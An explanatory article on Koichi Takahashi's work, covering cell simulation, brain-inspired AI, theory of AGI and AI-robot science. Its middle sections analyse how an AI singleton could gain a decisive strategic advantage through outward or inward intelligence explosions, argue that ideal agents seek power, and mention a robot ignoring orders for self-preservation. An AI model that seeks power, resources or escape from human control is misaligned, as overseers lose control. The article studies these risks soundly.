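# Koichi Takahashi on artificial general intelligence, AI-driven science and AI alignment in Japan

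## From cell simulation to theories of general AI

Koichi Takahashi (高橋恒一) is a Japanese computational biologist who works on automating science with AI and laboratory robots, and writes about how artificial general intelligence might arise and what would limit its power. He leads research at RIKEN, a large national research institute, and has long held posts at Keio University. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can handle a wide range of tasks as people do, although Takahashi notes that experts don't agree on a single definition. AI alignment means making AI systems act in line with human intentions and values. Definitions differ on whose intentions or interests count. *Building an AI Safety Research Ecosystem in Japan* (Takahashi, 2024) quotes one that refers to the developer's intentions and another that refers to people's collective interests.

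Takahashi came to AI from the simulation of living cells. In 1995 biologists published the genome of *Mycoplasma genitalium*, a bacterium with only about 580,000 base pairs, and Masaru Tomita of Keio University had the idea of simulating the whole organism on a computer. Takahashi joined Tomita's laboratory in April 1996 as a third-year undergraduate. According to *20th Anniversary of the E-Cell Project* (Takahashi, Naito and Sano, 2015), in November he proposed writing a general-purpose simulator, starting from the reaction rates of metabolic enzymes and the expression of their genes. By 29 December he had a first version of about 3,500 lines, which became the E-Cell System. The next summer Tomita and eight students spent six weeks near the American institute that had sequenced the bacterium, and assembled a virtual cell of 127 genes. It could take up glucose and make proteins and membrane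 lipids, but it could not divide or respond to its surroundings.

His doctoral work addressed how to simulate cell processes that need different kinds of calculation. Metabolism involves huge numbers of small molecules, so smooth differential equations describe it well. Gene expression involves few molecules and proceeds by chance, one event at a time. Takahashi's third version of E-Cell, released in 2004, let each kind of calculation advance on its own time step and used a shared discrete-event scheduler to keep them consistent. He later reused that scheduler design in his brain-inspired software.

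After a period at the Molecular Sciences Institute in Berkeley, he returned to Japan in October 2008 to start a simulation team at RIKEN. His current team's RIKEN page, *バイオコンピューティング研究チーム*, lists him as Team Director of the Laboratory for Biologically Inspired Computing as of April 2025. According to RIKEN's *Organization Chart*, in 2026 he also directs the common infrastructure and technology project of AGIS, a RIKEN programme that builds large AI models for science. His slides of June 2024 also list him as project professor at Keio and chair of the AI Alignment Network (ALIGN), a non-profit.

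### The whole brain architecture approach

Takahashi's earlier work on general AI took the brain as its model. Whole brain architecture is an approach to AGI that builds machine-learning modules modelled on brain regions and connects them as the brain does. Its main theorist, Hiroshi Yamakawa, chaired the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative (WBAI), a non-profit dating to August 2015 (Arakawa and Yamakawa, *The Whole Brain Architecture Initiative*). Takahashi was a vice-chair. Yamakawa's 2017 lecture slides, *全脳アーキテクチャ・アプローチ*, list him in that role with Yutaka Matsuo, and Takahashi signs as vice-chair in a WBAI post excerpted on the bookmarking site Hatena. He still gave WBAI as an affiliation in 2024.

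The project's central hypothesis is that the brain combines machine-learning devices, each with a well-defined function, in a fixed way, and that engineers can imitate this combination to build a machine with general abilities that match or exceed a human's. In a 2015 conference paper, *Design and Development of a Generic Software Platform for Cognitive Computing*, Takahashi, Itaya and colleagues broke this hypothesis into assumptions, each of which could be false. One is that the brain consists of computationally separate modules. Anatomists find distinct units at several scales, but modularity is not obvious because the cortex has so many connections that random wiring would link most pairs of its small columns in about two steps. Another assumption is that each module follows an algorithm that can be written down without copying every neuron. The hypothesis also requires that the modules,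 once joined, produce abilities that none of them has alone.

In *The whole brain architecture approach*, Yamakawa (2021) describes how developers would copy the brain's wiring at an intermediate scale. Large organs such as the hippocampus are too coarse to guide the design of functions, and the chemistry inside a neuron would add too much detail. The smallest unit is therefore a population of neurons of the same type in the same region. Neuroscientists first map these populations and their connections, using human data mainly for the neocortex and data from rodents and other primates for much of the rest.

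The second step assigns functions to the map. Designers choose a region and the overall job it performs, list as many ways as they can to split that job into parts that fit the wiring, and reject those that contradict findings in neuroscience, psychology, evolution or development. Yamakawa's worked example is the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain. Yamakawa assigns one population in the striatum the job of calculating the value of possible actions, and the neurons that send dopamine the job of calculating the gap between expected and received reward. The dopamine signal carries that error.

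Programmers can then build from the diagram with little knowledge of neuroscience. They begin with a simple rule-based version of every component and replace these one at a time with components that learn, because several components learning at once are hard to control. Software written for different tasks will contain different versions of the same brain region. Developers merge those versions so that the system can use what it learned from one task in another, and they keep checking the result against the map so that it continues to resemble the brain.

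Supporters expect generality largely because of merging. Their other reason is that there are too many ways to combine learning mechanisms to explore them all, and staying close to the brain, a working example of general intelligence, narrows the search. In a 2017 lecture, Yamakawa added that the neocortex acquires language, movement and spatial skill with much the same circuitry throughout.

The case for safety is weaker. In the same lecture, Yamakawa argues that brain-like AI would have a close affinity with human intelligence, including its system of values, and that a shared blueprint suits open development, which could make the first AGI a public good. He links these properties to transparency and human control. But people share a brain architecture and still pursue conflicting goals, so copying that architecture would not determine a machine's goals. Its reward signals and training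 would have to do that. Yamakawa himself illustrates autonomy with a robot that ignores an order so that it won't be broken. Open development spreads the benefits of a design, but it also makes the design available to people who would misuse it.

Takahashi's own contribution was mostly engineering. He led the development of BriCA (Brain-inspired Computing Architecture), software for running many learning modules together. Each module has inputs, outputs, an internal state and its own update interval. At each update, it reads the outputs of the modules connected to it, computes a result and publishes it as a list of numbers, a rough counterpart to the firing rates of neurons. Neurons rarely fire more than a thousand times a second, so Takahashi and colleagues aimed for a delay of about ten microseconds between modules. The prototype achieved about 0.1 microseconds inside a single process.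 In a modest demonstration, it ran an older architecture of Yamakawa's that explored a maze. Takahashi and colleagues wrote that making the larger idea convincing would require joining two, and preferably three or more, modules in a brain-like arrangement and obtaining cognitive functions that single modules could hardly achieve.

Takahashi continued this work from 2017 to 2021, leading a project funded by a government grant of 85 million yen. Takahashi (2022), in *Proposal and Demonstration of Asynchronous Parallel Information Processing Architecture*, reports an attempt to specify one standard circuit for the whole neocortex, with five inputs and three outputs. A neural network trained on video reproduced most of the circuit's outward behaviour, apart from two memory functions, but its internals were too complicated to make much more biologically realistic. The group also built a combined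 learner for the cortex and basal ganglia and confirmed that it ran. The project's clearest success was a training method in which each layer of a network learns from its own local error. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, the method came close to conventional accuracy and ran very efficiently across many processors. These components are useful, but they fall well short of testing the central hypothesis. Midway through the project, Takahashi (2018), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, described the idea of designing human-level agents from nearly separable modules as untested.

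### From transformers to Solomonoff induction

By May 2026 Takahashi was approaching AGI from mathematics. *AIロボット駆動科学とAGI*, his slides from that month on AI-driven science and AGI, starts from the scaling laws that researchers reported in 2020, according to which language models keep improving as developers increase their size, data and computation. He says that opinion is divided on whether such models lead to AGI, and that the important thing is to understand why they improve. He turns to the theory of universal intelligence to explain this.

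The theory needs a measure of how complicated something is. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Legg-Hutter intelligence, named after Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, scores an agent π by the reward V it can expect in every computable environment μ, and gives simple environments more weight:

Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

An agent that does well only at chess gets a low Legg-Hutter score, because chess is one term in an infinite sum. Wolpert and Macready showed in 1995 that all search algorithms perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem, a result known as the no free lunch theorem. Takahashi uses it to relate specialised AI, AGI and universal AI. A universal agent can still get a higher Legg-Hutter score than other agents, because the score gives some problems more weight than others.

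Solomonoff induction applies the same preference for simplicity to prediction. It is an uncomputable ideal that weights every program consistent with the data by its shortness:

M(x) = Σ_p 2^(−|p|), summed over programs p whose output begins with x

Suppose a 20-bit program prints 0101… forever, while a 30-bit program prints the same pattern for a thousand digits and then switches to ones. After a hundred digits both fit the data, but the shorter program has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times the weight, so the ideal predictor assigns a much higher probability to the pattern continuing than to the switch. No computer can carry out the full sum, because no general procedure can determine which programs will eventually produce the data.

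AIXI, which Hutter proposed in 2000, turns this predictor into an agent. It uses Solomonoff induction to predict the likely results of each course of action, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. AIXI is also uncomputable, but Takahashi points to a 2023 approximation, Self-AIXI, in which the agent predicts its own behaviour.

Takahashi connects this theory to the transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models. He writes that in 2024 and 2025 four research groups independently presented results in which transformer training approaches Solomonoff induction. He summarises three papers. Grau-Moya and colleagues treat universal prediction as something a network can learn, and give conditions under which it approaches the ideal. Young and Witbrock describe the transformer as an approximator of Solomonoff induction under idealised conditions. Wan and Mei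 treat large language models as finite, computable approximations to it. Since Solomonoff induction is the core of AIXI and sets a theoretical ceiling on learning, Takahashi concludes that nobody can rule out that the present race to scale will lead to AGI.

Real language models fall well short of those idealised conditions. A transformer of a given size does a bounded amount of computation for each word fragment it produces, whereas Solomonoff's programs may run for any length of time, and a short program that needs a trillion steps still carries a high weight. Letting a model write out intermediate steps eases this limit without removing it. Ordinary training may also fail to find suitable network weights, even if there is a proof that they exist or that the training objective has the right optimum. The ideal predictor has a guarantee for data from any computable source, but a language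 model learns from a particular collection of text, images and exercises and may do much worse on data unlike it.

Calling a model an approximation to Solomonoff induction also means little without knowing how quickly it approaches that ideal. A common file compressor is a computable approximation in a loose sense, and nobody expects larger compressors to become general intelligences. The argument needs a result on how fast the gap closes as parameters, data and computation grow. Scaling laws don't provide this, because they measure a model's error on text like its training text, not its distance from the ideal. Even a very good predictor supplies only one part of AIXI. The Legg-Hutter score counts rewards obtained by acting, so the system also needs planning, whether from further training or from software built around the model.

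These objections don't refute Takahashi's conclusion, because it is a modest one. The theory doesn't include an estimate of how likely scaling is to succeed, or when. It is a reply to the claim that predicting the next word is too narrow a task ever to yield general ability, because with rich enough data, better prediction can require a model of the process that produced the data.

### Biological anchors

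For a sense of distance Takahashi uses a chart of training computation, measured in arithmetic operations. It has three marks:

| Anchor | Operations | Takahashi's description |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | about 10²⁷ | all the computation one human brain does in a lifetime |
| Genome | about 10³³ | computation for the developmental information in the genome and the building of neural circuits |
| Evolution | about 10⁴¹ | everything animal nervous systems have computed in some 500 million years |

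He places the leading models of 2026 at the lifetime anchor, six orders of magnitude below the genome anchor and fourteen below the evolution anchor.

The chart credits Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors*, along with a book chapter. Cotra was estimating when AI might change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, which is not quite the same target as AGI. She used six anchors, three of which Takahashi leaves out. For those three, she assumed a network that runs on about as much computation as a brain and estimated how much training it would need. She gave them about 65 per cent of her weight, against 5 per cent for the lifetime anchor and 10 per cent each for genome and evolution, so the chart keeps the outer parts of her range and drops most of the middle. Her median date was around 2050, which she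 moved to about 2040 in 2022.

The chart's lifetime figure is also about forty times higher than Takahashi's 2018 paper implies. He put the brain at about 10¹⁶ calculations a second, and eighty years is roughly 2.5 × 10⁹ seconds, so a lifetime comes to about 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations. Cotra also began from a lower product and then set her anchor well above it. If a lifetime's computation is taken literally as this product, AI training passed it some time before 2026. Cotra's figures also assumed the algorithms of 2020, and she expected the requirement to halve every two or three years as methods improved. A fixed gap of six orders of magnitude doesn't account for that improvement.

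The brain plays a much smaller part in this account than it did in 2015. Takahashi wanted to copy its division into regions then, and now he uses it to estimate how much computation learning might take. His 2026 argument about AGI mentions neither BriCA nor the maps of brain wiring. His grant report described backpropagation, the standard method of training neural networks, as a severe obstacle to scaling because it makes the whole network update in step. Developers still managed to scale networks with backpropagation, using a design that, as Takahashi now explains, had removed recurrent connections so that the work could run in parallel. WBAI is still interested in the brain. Yamakawa (2026) was inviting nominations for its annual research award in April, and Hatena carries a WBAI notice for an event on combining foundation models and neuroscience to reach AGI.

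## Four futures for machine intelligence and the physical limits on them

In a paper he presented to the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence in June 2018, Takahashi asked how powerful a single system could become if developers build AGI. The society's journal published the paper that November, and an English translation followed in 2023. Takahashi sorts the long-run outcomes into four scenarios and looks for the constraints that would determine which one occurs. He doesn't give dates or probabilities.

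He starts from four assumptions. The first is that any technology physics allows will arrive if people invest enough in it. The second is that somebody will make that investment if the technology promises an economic or other benefit. The third is that inventions spread, so everyone eventually shares them. The fourth is that imbalances of power between competitors settle into an equilibrium, although a chance event can make an outcome permanent before that happens. The last two assumptions count against a lasting takeover, but they would not hold if a developer kept its methods secret or a machine prevented rivals from copying it.

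### The four scenarios

In the singleton scenario, one agent keeps improving itself until it gains a decisive strategic advantage. Takahashi takes this term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where it means a lead large enough for complete world domination. Takahashi instead defines it as having an effective countermeasure to every possible move by opponents. This standard is harder to meet, because an agent that struck first or went unnoticed might dominate its opponents without being able to counter every move they could have made. An argument that no agent can meet Takahashi's standard therefore does not rule out a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense.

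In the multipolar scenario, a singleton is technically possible, but treaties, politics or the agents' effects on one another keep any agent from becoming one. A shift in power or an act of terrorism could still produce one. In the ecosystem scenario, a technical limit makes machine performance level off before any agent gains a decisive advantage. Many agents come to depend on one another, and people depend on them. Nobody could switch off such a network, any more than they could the Internet or the power grid today, and its overall behaviour might be unpredictable. Its agents could be less intelligent than people, about as intelligent, or more intelligent. In the upper-bound scenario, machines stay below the human level and never learn to operate without human instructions.

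### Six constraints

| Constraint | What it limits | Effect on the scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Acting without instructions in varied situations | Keeps the world in the upper-bound scenario unless engineers overcome it |
| Improving self-structure | Designing a better agent with the same computing power | Overcoming it offers another way out of the upper-bound scenario |
| Thermodynamic efficiency | Computation per joule | Restricts growth on a fixed energy supply |
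| Updating physical infrastructure | The speed of hardware improvement | Overcoming it opens the inward route to a singleton |
| Relative advantage | Turning better prediction into dominance | Blocks the outward route to a singleton |
| Locality | How fast an agent spread over a distance can respond | Blocks the outward route to a singleton |

Takahashi sees no physical barrier to autonomy. On a materialist view, a machine that carried out the same computation as a brain would have the same cognitive abilities, although nobody knows how much effort it would take to design one. How easily an agent can improve itself depends heavily on whether its design divides into modules. Suppose an agent has ten modules with 100 possible versions of each. Testing every combination takes 10²⁰ trials, but if the modules are independent, testing them one at a time takes only 1,000.

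A singleton has to overcome all six constraints, and Takahashi distinguishes two ways of doing so. In an outward intelligence explosion, an agent takes control of most of the available computing resources. In an inward one, it repeatedly upgrades its own hardware, so that a small initial lead grows exponentially. Whether a singleton emerges or the world stays multipolar may depend on designers' ability to limit the agents' tendency to acquire resources.

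The time that experiments take is the main limit on the speed of the inward route. Hardware that uses a new physical effect needs testing, and a test can't finish before the physical process does. Simulation often doesn't help, because a computer that models matter in finer detail than the effect itself usually runs slower than real time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical paper published by the research group Forethought, also gives a pivotal role to the time each cycle of the feedback loop takes. It shows that growth towards infinity in a finite time is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest, but it also describes faster-than-exponential growth that doesn't reach infinity in a finite time. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that the case for rapid self-improvement rests on poorly supported assumptions about growth.

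Slow experiments are weaker evidence against a singleton than against a sudden explosion, because they also delay an agent's rivals and laboratories can run many experiments in parallel. Dominance depends on whether one agent completes the cycle faster than the others or gains more from each cycle.

### The energy limit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing information has a minimum cost in heat. Erasure turns two possible states of a memory into one, which lowers the memory's entropy, and heat has to carry that entropy into the surroundings. The least heat for one bit is

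k_B T ln 2 ≈ 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 kelvin

where k_B is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. A transistor switch uses about 10⁻¹⁷ joules, or roughly 3,500 times the limit. Takahashi rounds this to 10,000.

He estimates that an arithmetic operation on N-bit numbers loses between N and N log N bits. For ten-bit numbers that is 10 to 33 bits, so the operation needs at least 2.9 × 10⁻²⁰ to 9.5 × 10⁻²⁰ joules. His paper gives this minimum as about 10⁻¹⁸ joules, which is ten times too high even for 33 bits. He gives the brain's speed as 10¹⁶ calculations a second and its power as 10 watts, which works out to 10⁻¹⁵ joules per calculation. If a brain's calculation is comparable to a ten-bit operation, the brain uses about 10,000 times the minimum energy, rather than the 1,000 times implied by the paper's figure.

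The correction strengthens his conclusion that physics allows an ordinary device with the computing power of a brain. At the physical minimum, such a device would use about a milliwatt, so 10 watts would support the equivalent of 10,000 brains. Existing chips are much less efficient. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026) assumes 2.5 × 10¹¹ operations per joule in a worked example on training language models. At that rate, 10¹⁶ operations a second would take 40 kilowatts, far more than a brain uses, but a data centre drawing 100 megawatts could power 2,500 such machines. The Landauer limit therefore does not prevent computation far beyond the human level.

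### Prediction and distance

Takahashi argues that an agent gains a relative advantage over others with similar physical resources mainly by predicting what they will do. It has to predict further ahead than their reaction time and the delay in communicating with them. He also argues that the benefit of extra computation generally grows only with the logarithm of computing power, because many problems take polynomial or exponential time to solve. An agent would therefore need an overwhelming lead to be safe from attack.

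This holds for exponential problems but not for polynomial ones. If a problem of size n takes n³ steps, a thousand times more computation solves problems ten times as large. Mathematics has also moved since 2018. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that 3-SAT, a basic problem in logic, needs exponential time, and many results about the difficulty of other problems relied on it. OpenAI released a refutation on 26 October 2026. Lance Fortnow (October 2026), in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, reports that it came with a machine-checked proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic published its own refutation the same month, and the algorithm in its paper, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026), takes fewer steps on large problems than 2^(cn) for any positive constant c. The effect on Takahashi's argument depends on how many fewer. A running time of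 2^√n serves as an illustration:

| Running time | Largest problem in T = 2⁴⁰ steps | Largest problem in T = 2⁵⁰ steps | Growth of solvable size |
|---|---|---|---|
| n³ | about 10,300 | about 104,000 | T^(1/3) |
| 2^√n | 1,600 | 2,500 | (log₂ T)² |
| 2ⁿ | 40 | 50 | log₂ T |

Logarithmic growth on one scale can also mean a decisive advantage on another. On the Elo scale for chess players, a lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one. If each doubling of computation added 60 points, a thousandfold advantage in computation would add about 600 points and raise the odds to roughly 32 to one. Takahashi's argument is stronger when the agent must predict a chaotic environment, because small errors grow exponentially. If errors in a forecast double every day, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only ten days.

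Takahashi assumes that power returns to equilibrium, but he allows that an agent might get a temporary, nearly decisive lead by luck and make it permanent before the others catch up. He compares this to a "frozen accident" in the history of life, where a chance event settles everything that comes after. The return to equilibrium therefore prevents permanent dominance only if it happens quickly enough.

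The locality constraint comes from the speed of light. An agent can't respond as a unit faster than signals travel between its parts, so spreading out to get more computers makes it slower. It could put copies of itself in distant places, but then the copies would have to agree. Takahashi cites two theorems that limit such agreement. Under the CAP theorem, the computers in a network that splits can't all keep answering requests and also guarantee that their data match. Under the FLP theorem, no fixed procedure can guarantee agreement in finite time if messages can take arbitrarily long and even one computer might fail. He acknowledges that engineers can often get around both limits by waiting.

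The constraint is loose on Earth, where light could travel halfway around the planet in about 67 milliseconds. Takahashi puts the brain's response time at about 100 milliseconds, so a planet-wide agent could in principle react as fast as a person, although a compact machine could react much faster than either. Copies with the same goals also don't need to agree on every decision. They could follow a shared plan but act separately, as army units do, and still dominate everyone else together.

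### Bits per joule

The 2018 paper's energy argument was incomplete, because the Landauer limit applies to erasing information and reversible computers need not erase any. Takahashi and Yusuke Hayashi, a researcher and director at ALIGN, address this by asking how much an agent can learn or control per joule.

Their measure of learning uses epiplexity, the amount of structure in its environment that a learner has encoded in its internal state. Let Z describe the environment and W the agent's state. The epiplexity gained in one episode is the number of bits about Z in the new state beyond those in the old one:

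ΔI = I(W_after; Z | W_before)

Suppose Z specifies which of 1,024 equally likely mazes the agent is in. An agent that starts with no idea and ends up certain has gained ten bits. Thermodynamic epiplexity per joule is ΔI divided by the energy consumed.

The measure of control uses empowerment, the most information an agent's actions can carry about its future states. An agent that can reliably bring about any of eight distinguishable outcomes has three bits. Empowerment per joule is the highest ratio of this information to the expected energy cost of the actions:

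η = max I(A; O) / E[cost(A)]

where A is a sequence of actions, O is what the agent's sensors register afterwards, and the maximum is over ways of choosing actions.

The bound on learning takes three steps. Takahashi and Hayashi begin with an inequality that Goldt and Seifert derived in 2017, which limits what a learner can find out about its data X:

I(W_after; X | W_before) ≤ (ΔS + Q/T) / (k_B ln 2)

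Here ΔS is the change in the learner's physical entropy and Q is the heat it releases. Next, the agent knows its environment only through the data, so it can't learn more about Z than about X, and the limit also applies to ΔI. Finally, an agent that works in repeated cycles with a fixed memory has to overwrite old contents to store new ones. Its entropy then stays the same on average, so ΔS is zero:

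ΔI / Q ≤ 1 / (k_B T ln 2) ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits per joule at 300 kelvin

The result holds only if the calculation includes everything the agent uses up. Takahashi and Hayashi prove this with a memory of n blank bits. Reversible logic gates can copy an n-bit description of the environment into the memory while releasing arbitrarily little heat, if they work slowly enough, so the bits learned per joule have no upper limit. But blanking the memory beforehand takes energy, and the saving disappears when that energy is included.

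Quantum computers face the same problem. Their operations are reversible between the start and the final measurement, but preparing the quantum bits in a known state erases what they held before, and measurement is irreversible. An agent that repeats this cycle uses energy for both steps each time. Takahashi makes this argument in *Bits per Joule*, a post on the forum LessWrong dated 6 February 2026. The paper's proof deals with reversible gates in general. A limit on bits per joule doesn't stop a quantum computer from solving some problems in fewer steps.

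Takahashi and Hayashi derive no comparable bound for control, but they propose the Landauer scale as a plausible benchmark. Empowerment differs from strategic power because it counts distinguishable outcomes regardless of their importance. For example, an agent that decides whether to launch a missile has one bit of control, while one that can switch ten lamps on and off has ten bits.

The practical version of the learning measure depends on conventions too. Takahashi and Hayashi compare two language models from the Pythia family, with 410 million and one billion parameters. They estimate that the larger one saves 0.45 bits for each word fragment it predicts. For one billion fragments, the saving is 4.5 × 10⁸ bits. Training the larger model takes about 4.4 × 10⁹ joules more, so the score is 0.1 bits per joule. If they had chosen a trillion fragments, the same models would have scored 100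 bits per joule. The score can be used to compare systems tested in the same way, but it doesn't measure their distance from the physical limit.

In *Intelligence as Useful Structure*, Djordjevic (2026) objects that such measures don't distinguish useful structure from other structure. In his toy example, an agent must respond to one bit to survive and can ignore another. An agent that learns the rule stores one bit, while one that memorises every case stores two. Both act perfectly in training, but when Djordjevic varied the number of irrelevant bits, the rule learner coped in every environment and the memoriser in only 54 per cent of them. A measure that counts both bits still rates the memoriser higher. Takahashi and Hayashi let the designer of each benchmark define Z, so the designer can avoid this problem by including only what matters, but what counts as intelligent then depends on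 the designer's judgement.

Their paper is about measuring efficiency, and they connect it to a takeover only in *Bits per Joule*, where Takahashi calls the connection speculative. On his reading, thermodynamics limits an inward explosion and locality limits an outward one, so beyond a certain size a single agent would break up into partly independent ones. He concedes that neither limit prevents a decisive advantage within a bounded region such as Earth, and that a local takeoff, meaning a rapid rise in capability, remains a concern. The thermodynamic limit is also far from current hardware. At the efficiency assumed in the Pythia example, chips use about 40 million times the minimum energy for a ten-bit operation, which leaves room for some 25 doublings of efficiency.

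### Power-seeking in universal agents

A limit on power matters more if advanced agents tend to seek it. Hayashi and Takahashi (2025) argue in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* that ideal agents do seek power. The usual explanation is instrumental, because resources and freedom of action help an agent get almost any reward. Hayashi and Takahashi add an intrinsic motive. They claim that an agent also acquires control as a direct result of reducing its uncertainty and keeping its options open.

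They work with Self-AIXI, the version of AIXI that predicts its own behaviour. It holds a weighted mixture of policies, ζ, and with experience this mixture approaches the optimal policy π*. Exact empowerment is hard to compute, so researchers estimate it with an approximation called variational empowerment. The key equation, in simplified notation, is

variational empowerment = empowerment − Σ D_KL(π* ‖ ζ)

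The last term adds up the differences between the two policies over the coming actions, and it is zero when they match. As the agent learns, the difference shrinks and variational empowerment rises. Hayashi and Takahashi conclude that a universal agent maximises empowerment.

The equation doesn't support that conclusion. Variational empowerment is a lower bound on empowerment, and the difference between the policies is the gap between that bound and the true value. Closing the gap makes the estimate accurate without giving the agent any more control. For example, suppose an agent can bring about eight outcomes in one room and two in another, and all the reward is in the second. An optimal agent goes to the second room and stays there. As it learns, its variational empowerment rises to one bit and the bound becomes tight, but its empowerment would have been three bits in the first room.

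Another problem is that Hayashi and Takahashi's equation treats the optimal policy as the one that maximizes empowerment. Empowerment is a maximum over all ways of choosing actions, and reaching it usually means spreading choices across many different outcomes. In a predictable environment with one best course of action, however, the optimal policy always does the same thing, so its actions carry no information. The convergence step also needs more support. Earlier work showed that Self-AIXI eventually earns as much reward as the optimal policy, but two policies can earn the same reward while choosing different actions.

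These objections don't affect the instrumental argument, which never depended on the equation. An agent whose designers reward it for empowerment would also seek control. But the claim that control-seeking follows from optimality itself remains unproved, although Takahashi describes it as proved in his 2026 post. Hayashi and Takahashi report no experiments, and their theory assumes that computation is unlimited and that the agent's hypotheses include the true environment. A simple simulation could test the claim by placing the best reward where the agent has little control and measuring the agent's exact empowerment as it learns.

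### Takahashi on catastrophic risk

Takahashi doesn't treat physical limits as a reason to dismiss catastrophic risk. At an open forum on AI governance on 30 June 2024, he said that discussion in Japan had concentrated on immediate problems such as bias, copyright and false information, with relatively little attention to long-term dangers. His slides list catastrophic and existential risks from more capable AI, including uncontrollable systems, autonomous weapons, biological and cyber attacks, and state surveillance. They contain no estimate of the probability of extinction.

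Most of those dangers don't require a singleton. People could use AI to make a biological weapon in any of his four scenarios, and in the ecosystem scenario they could lose control of the machines even though no single agent controls them. Hayashi and Takahashi also warn that an AI with a harmless-looking goal may not be safe, giving the example of an AI scientist that pursues truth purely out of curiosity.

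## Automating science with AI and robots

Takahashi turned to laboratory robots because his cell models needed more measurements, and more accurate ones, than experiments done by hand had ever supplied, as he explained in *AI搭載ロボットで生命科学研究加速* (2023), an interview for the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST). In 2015 he became chief information officer of the Robotic Biology Institute, a start-up that develops humanoid laboratory robots, and from 2018 he led a JST-funded project on robotic biology. He calls the wider programme AI-robot driven science. It aims to join hypothesis, experiment and analysis in one cycle that AI and laboratory robots run.

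### The research cycle

The cycle starts with a hypothesis, which can be a statement, an equation or a model. Deduction or simulation turns it into a prediction, and an experiment produces data to test it. Induction, including machine learning, finds regularities in the data. The system then combines those regularities with existing knowledge to propose a new hypothesis, a step that philosophers call abduction. For example, a model of yeast might predict that cells without a certain gene will grow at half speed. A robot removes the gene and measures the growth. If the cells grow normally, the software might propose that a second gene does the same job.

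Experiment, theory, simulation and data analysis each cover part of the research cycle. In *Accelerating Life Sciences by AI and Robotic Biology*, Takahashi presents automation as a fifth paradigm that joins them. His central hypothesis is that people can build a machine that autonomously produces non-trivial scientific knowledge by automating the processes of research together. One clear success would confirm this hypothesis, but failures could not refute it. He also sets no threshold for "non-trivial".

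Takahashi argues that the approach would solve three problems. The first is that the steps of research are disconnected, because people carry samples between machines and interpret the readings. JST's English project summary calls these operators "glues". The second is that scientific fields are divided. Takahashi wants to reunite them with foundation models, large AI models that would do for scientific data what language models do for text. The comparison is imperfect, because language models could learn from a huge stock of existing text, while laboratories record measurements in different ways and leave many conditions out. The third is that human hands and minds are limited. Robots could run far more experiments in parallel, and AI could work with systems, such as cells and climates, that are hard to understand by simplifying them.

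### The stem-cell experiment

Takahashi's main demonstration concerns induced pluripotent stem (iPS) cells, which scientists make by reprogramming ordinary cells so that they can develop into other types. *Robotic search for optimal cell culture in regenerative medicine* (Kanda, Tsuzuki and colleagues, 2022), which Takahashi co-wrote, describes a search for better ways to turn iPS cells into retinal pigment epithelial cells. These cells form a layer that supports the light-sensitive part of the eye, and doctors have transplanted them in clinical research.

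Kanda and colleagues used Maholo, a two-armed humanoid robot that handles pipettes, plates and an incubator. The robot first followed the usual manual protocol in 48 small wells. Retinal pigment cells turn brown, so the team scored each well by the fraction of its area that pigmented cells covered. The average was 0.39, which the team considered insufficient. They suggested that written protocols leave out physical details, including how people move.

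They then chose seven settings to vary, which together allowed about 200 million combinations. Two were the concentration and duration of a chemical treatment before the cells moved to new plates. Three applied during the move and set how long an enzyme loosened the cells, how hard the robot pipetted, and how much of the surface it covered. The last two controlled the timing of nutrients and chemicals afterwards.

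The team searched these with batch Bayesian optimisation. A statistical model uses the results so far to estimate the score of every untested combination and how uncertain that estimate is. The algorithm then calculates the expected improvement:

EI(x) = E[max(0, f(x) − f_best)]

Here f(x) is the unknown score of combination x, and f_best is the best score so far. If f_best is 0.80, a combination certain to score 0.81 has an expected improvement of 0.01, while one with an even chance of scoring 0.60 or 0.90 has 0.05, so the algorithm ranks the second one higher. Because each culture takes about 40 days, the team tested 48 combinations at once. After each choice, the algorithm lowered the value of similar combinations so that the batch did not cluster.

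The best scores in the three rounds were 0.86, 0.83 and 0.91. One well failed, which left 143 conditions tested in 111 days. The team then repeated the five best conditions from the last round, with three wells for each. Their averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.81, and the highest was 88 per cent above the original protocol's 0.43. It was well below the best single score of 0.91, as one would expect after picking the best of many noisy results. Including the first trial and the repeats, the team ran 216 cultures in 185 days.

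The 88 per cent is the robot's improvement over its own starting point. *Bayesian Optimization in Bioprocess Engineering*, a 2025 review, wrongly describes it as an improvement over the best manual cultures. Takahashi says that the system cut five years of research to half a year. Kanda and colleagues did not compare the algorithm with experts or a random search using the same number of wells, so the experiment doesn't measure how much of the improvement came from the algorithm.

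People also did much of the work. They chose the protocol, the seven settings, their ranges and the score. They thawed the stem cells and grew them for the first week, prepared reagents for the robot's sessions, photographed the final plates and purified the cells. The purified cells had the expected marker genes and proteins, but pigmentation is only one of the criteria for a transplant. Takahashi's final report to JST describes the search as free of human intervention, which is true of the choice of conditions between rounds but not of the whole experiment. *Implementing robotics and artificial intelligence*, a commentary in the journal *eLife*, praises the work but notes that the platform needs further improvement to work from start to finish.

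### Seven levels of autonomy

Takahashi conceived a scale of autonomy for scientific AI at a workshop at the Alan Turing Institute in London in February 2020. At the same meeting, researchers from Japan, Britain and the United States took up Hiroaki Kitano's Nobel Turing Challenge, which aims to develop, by 2050, AI that autonomously makes discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize. Takahashi helps organise the follow-up workshops, and says that the challenge influenced Japan's Moonshot research programme. According to Harada's *人と AI ロボットの創造的共進化によるサイエンス開拓*, the programme aims to develop AI robots that automatically seek scientific principles and solutions for specific problems by 2030, and systems that think and act for themselves across the natural sciences by 2050.

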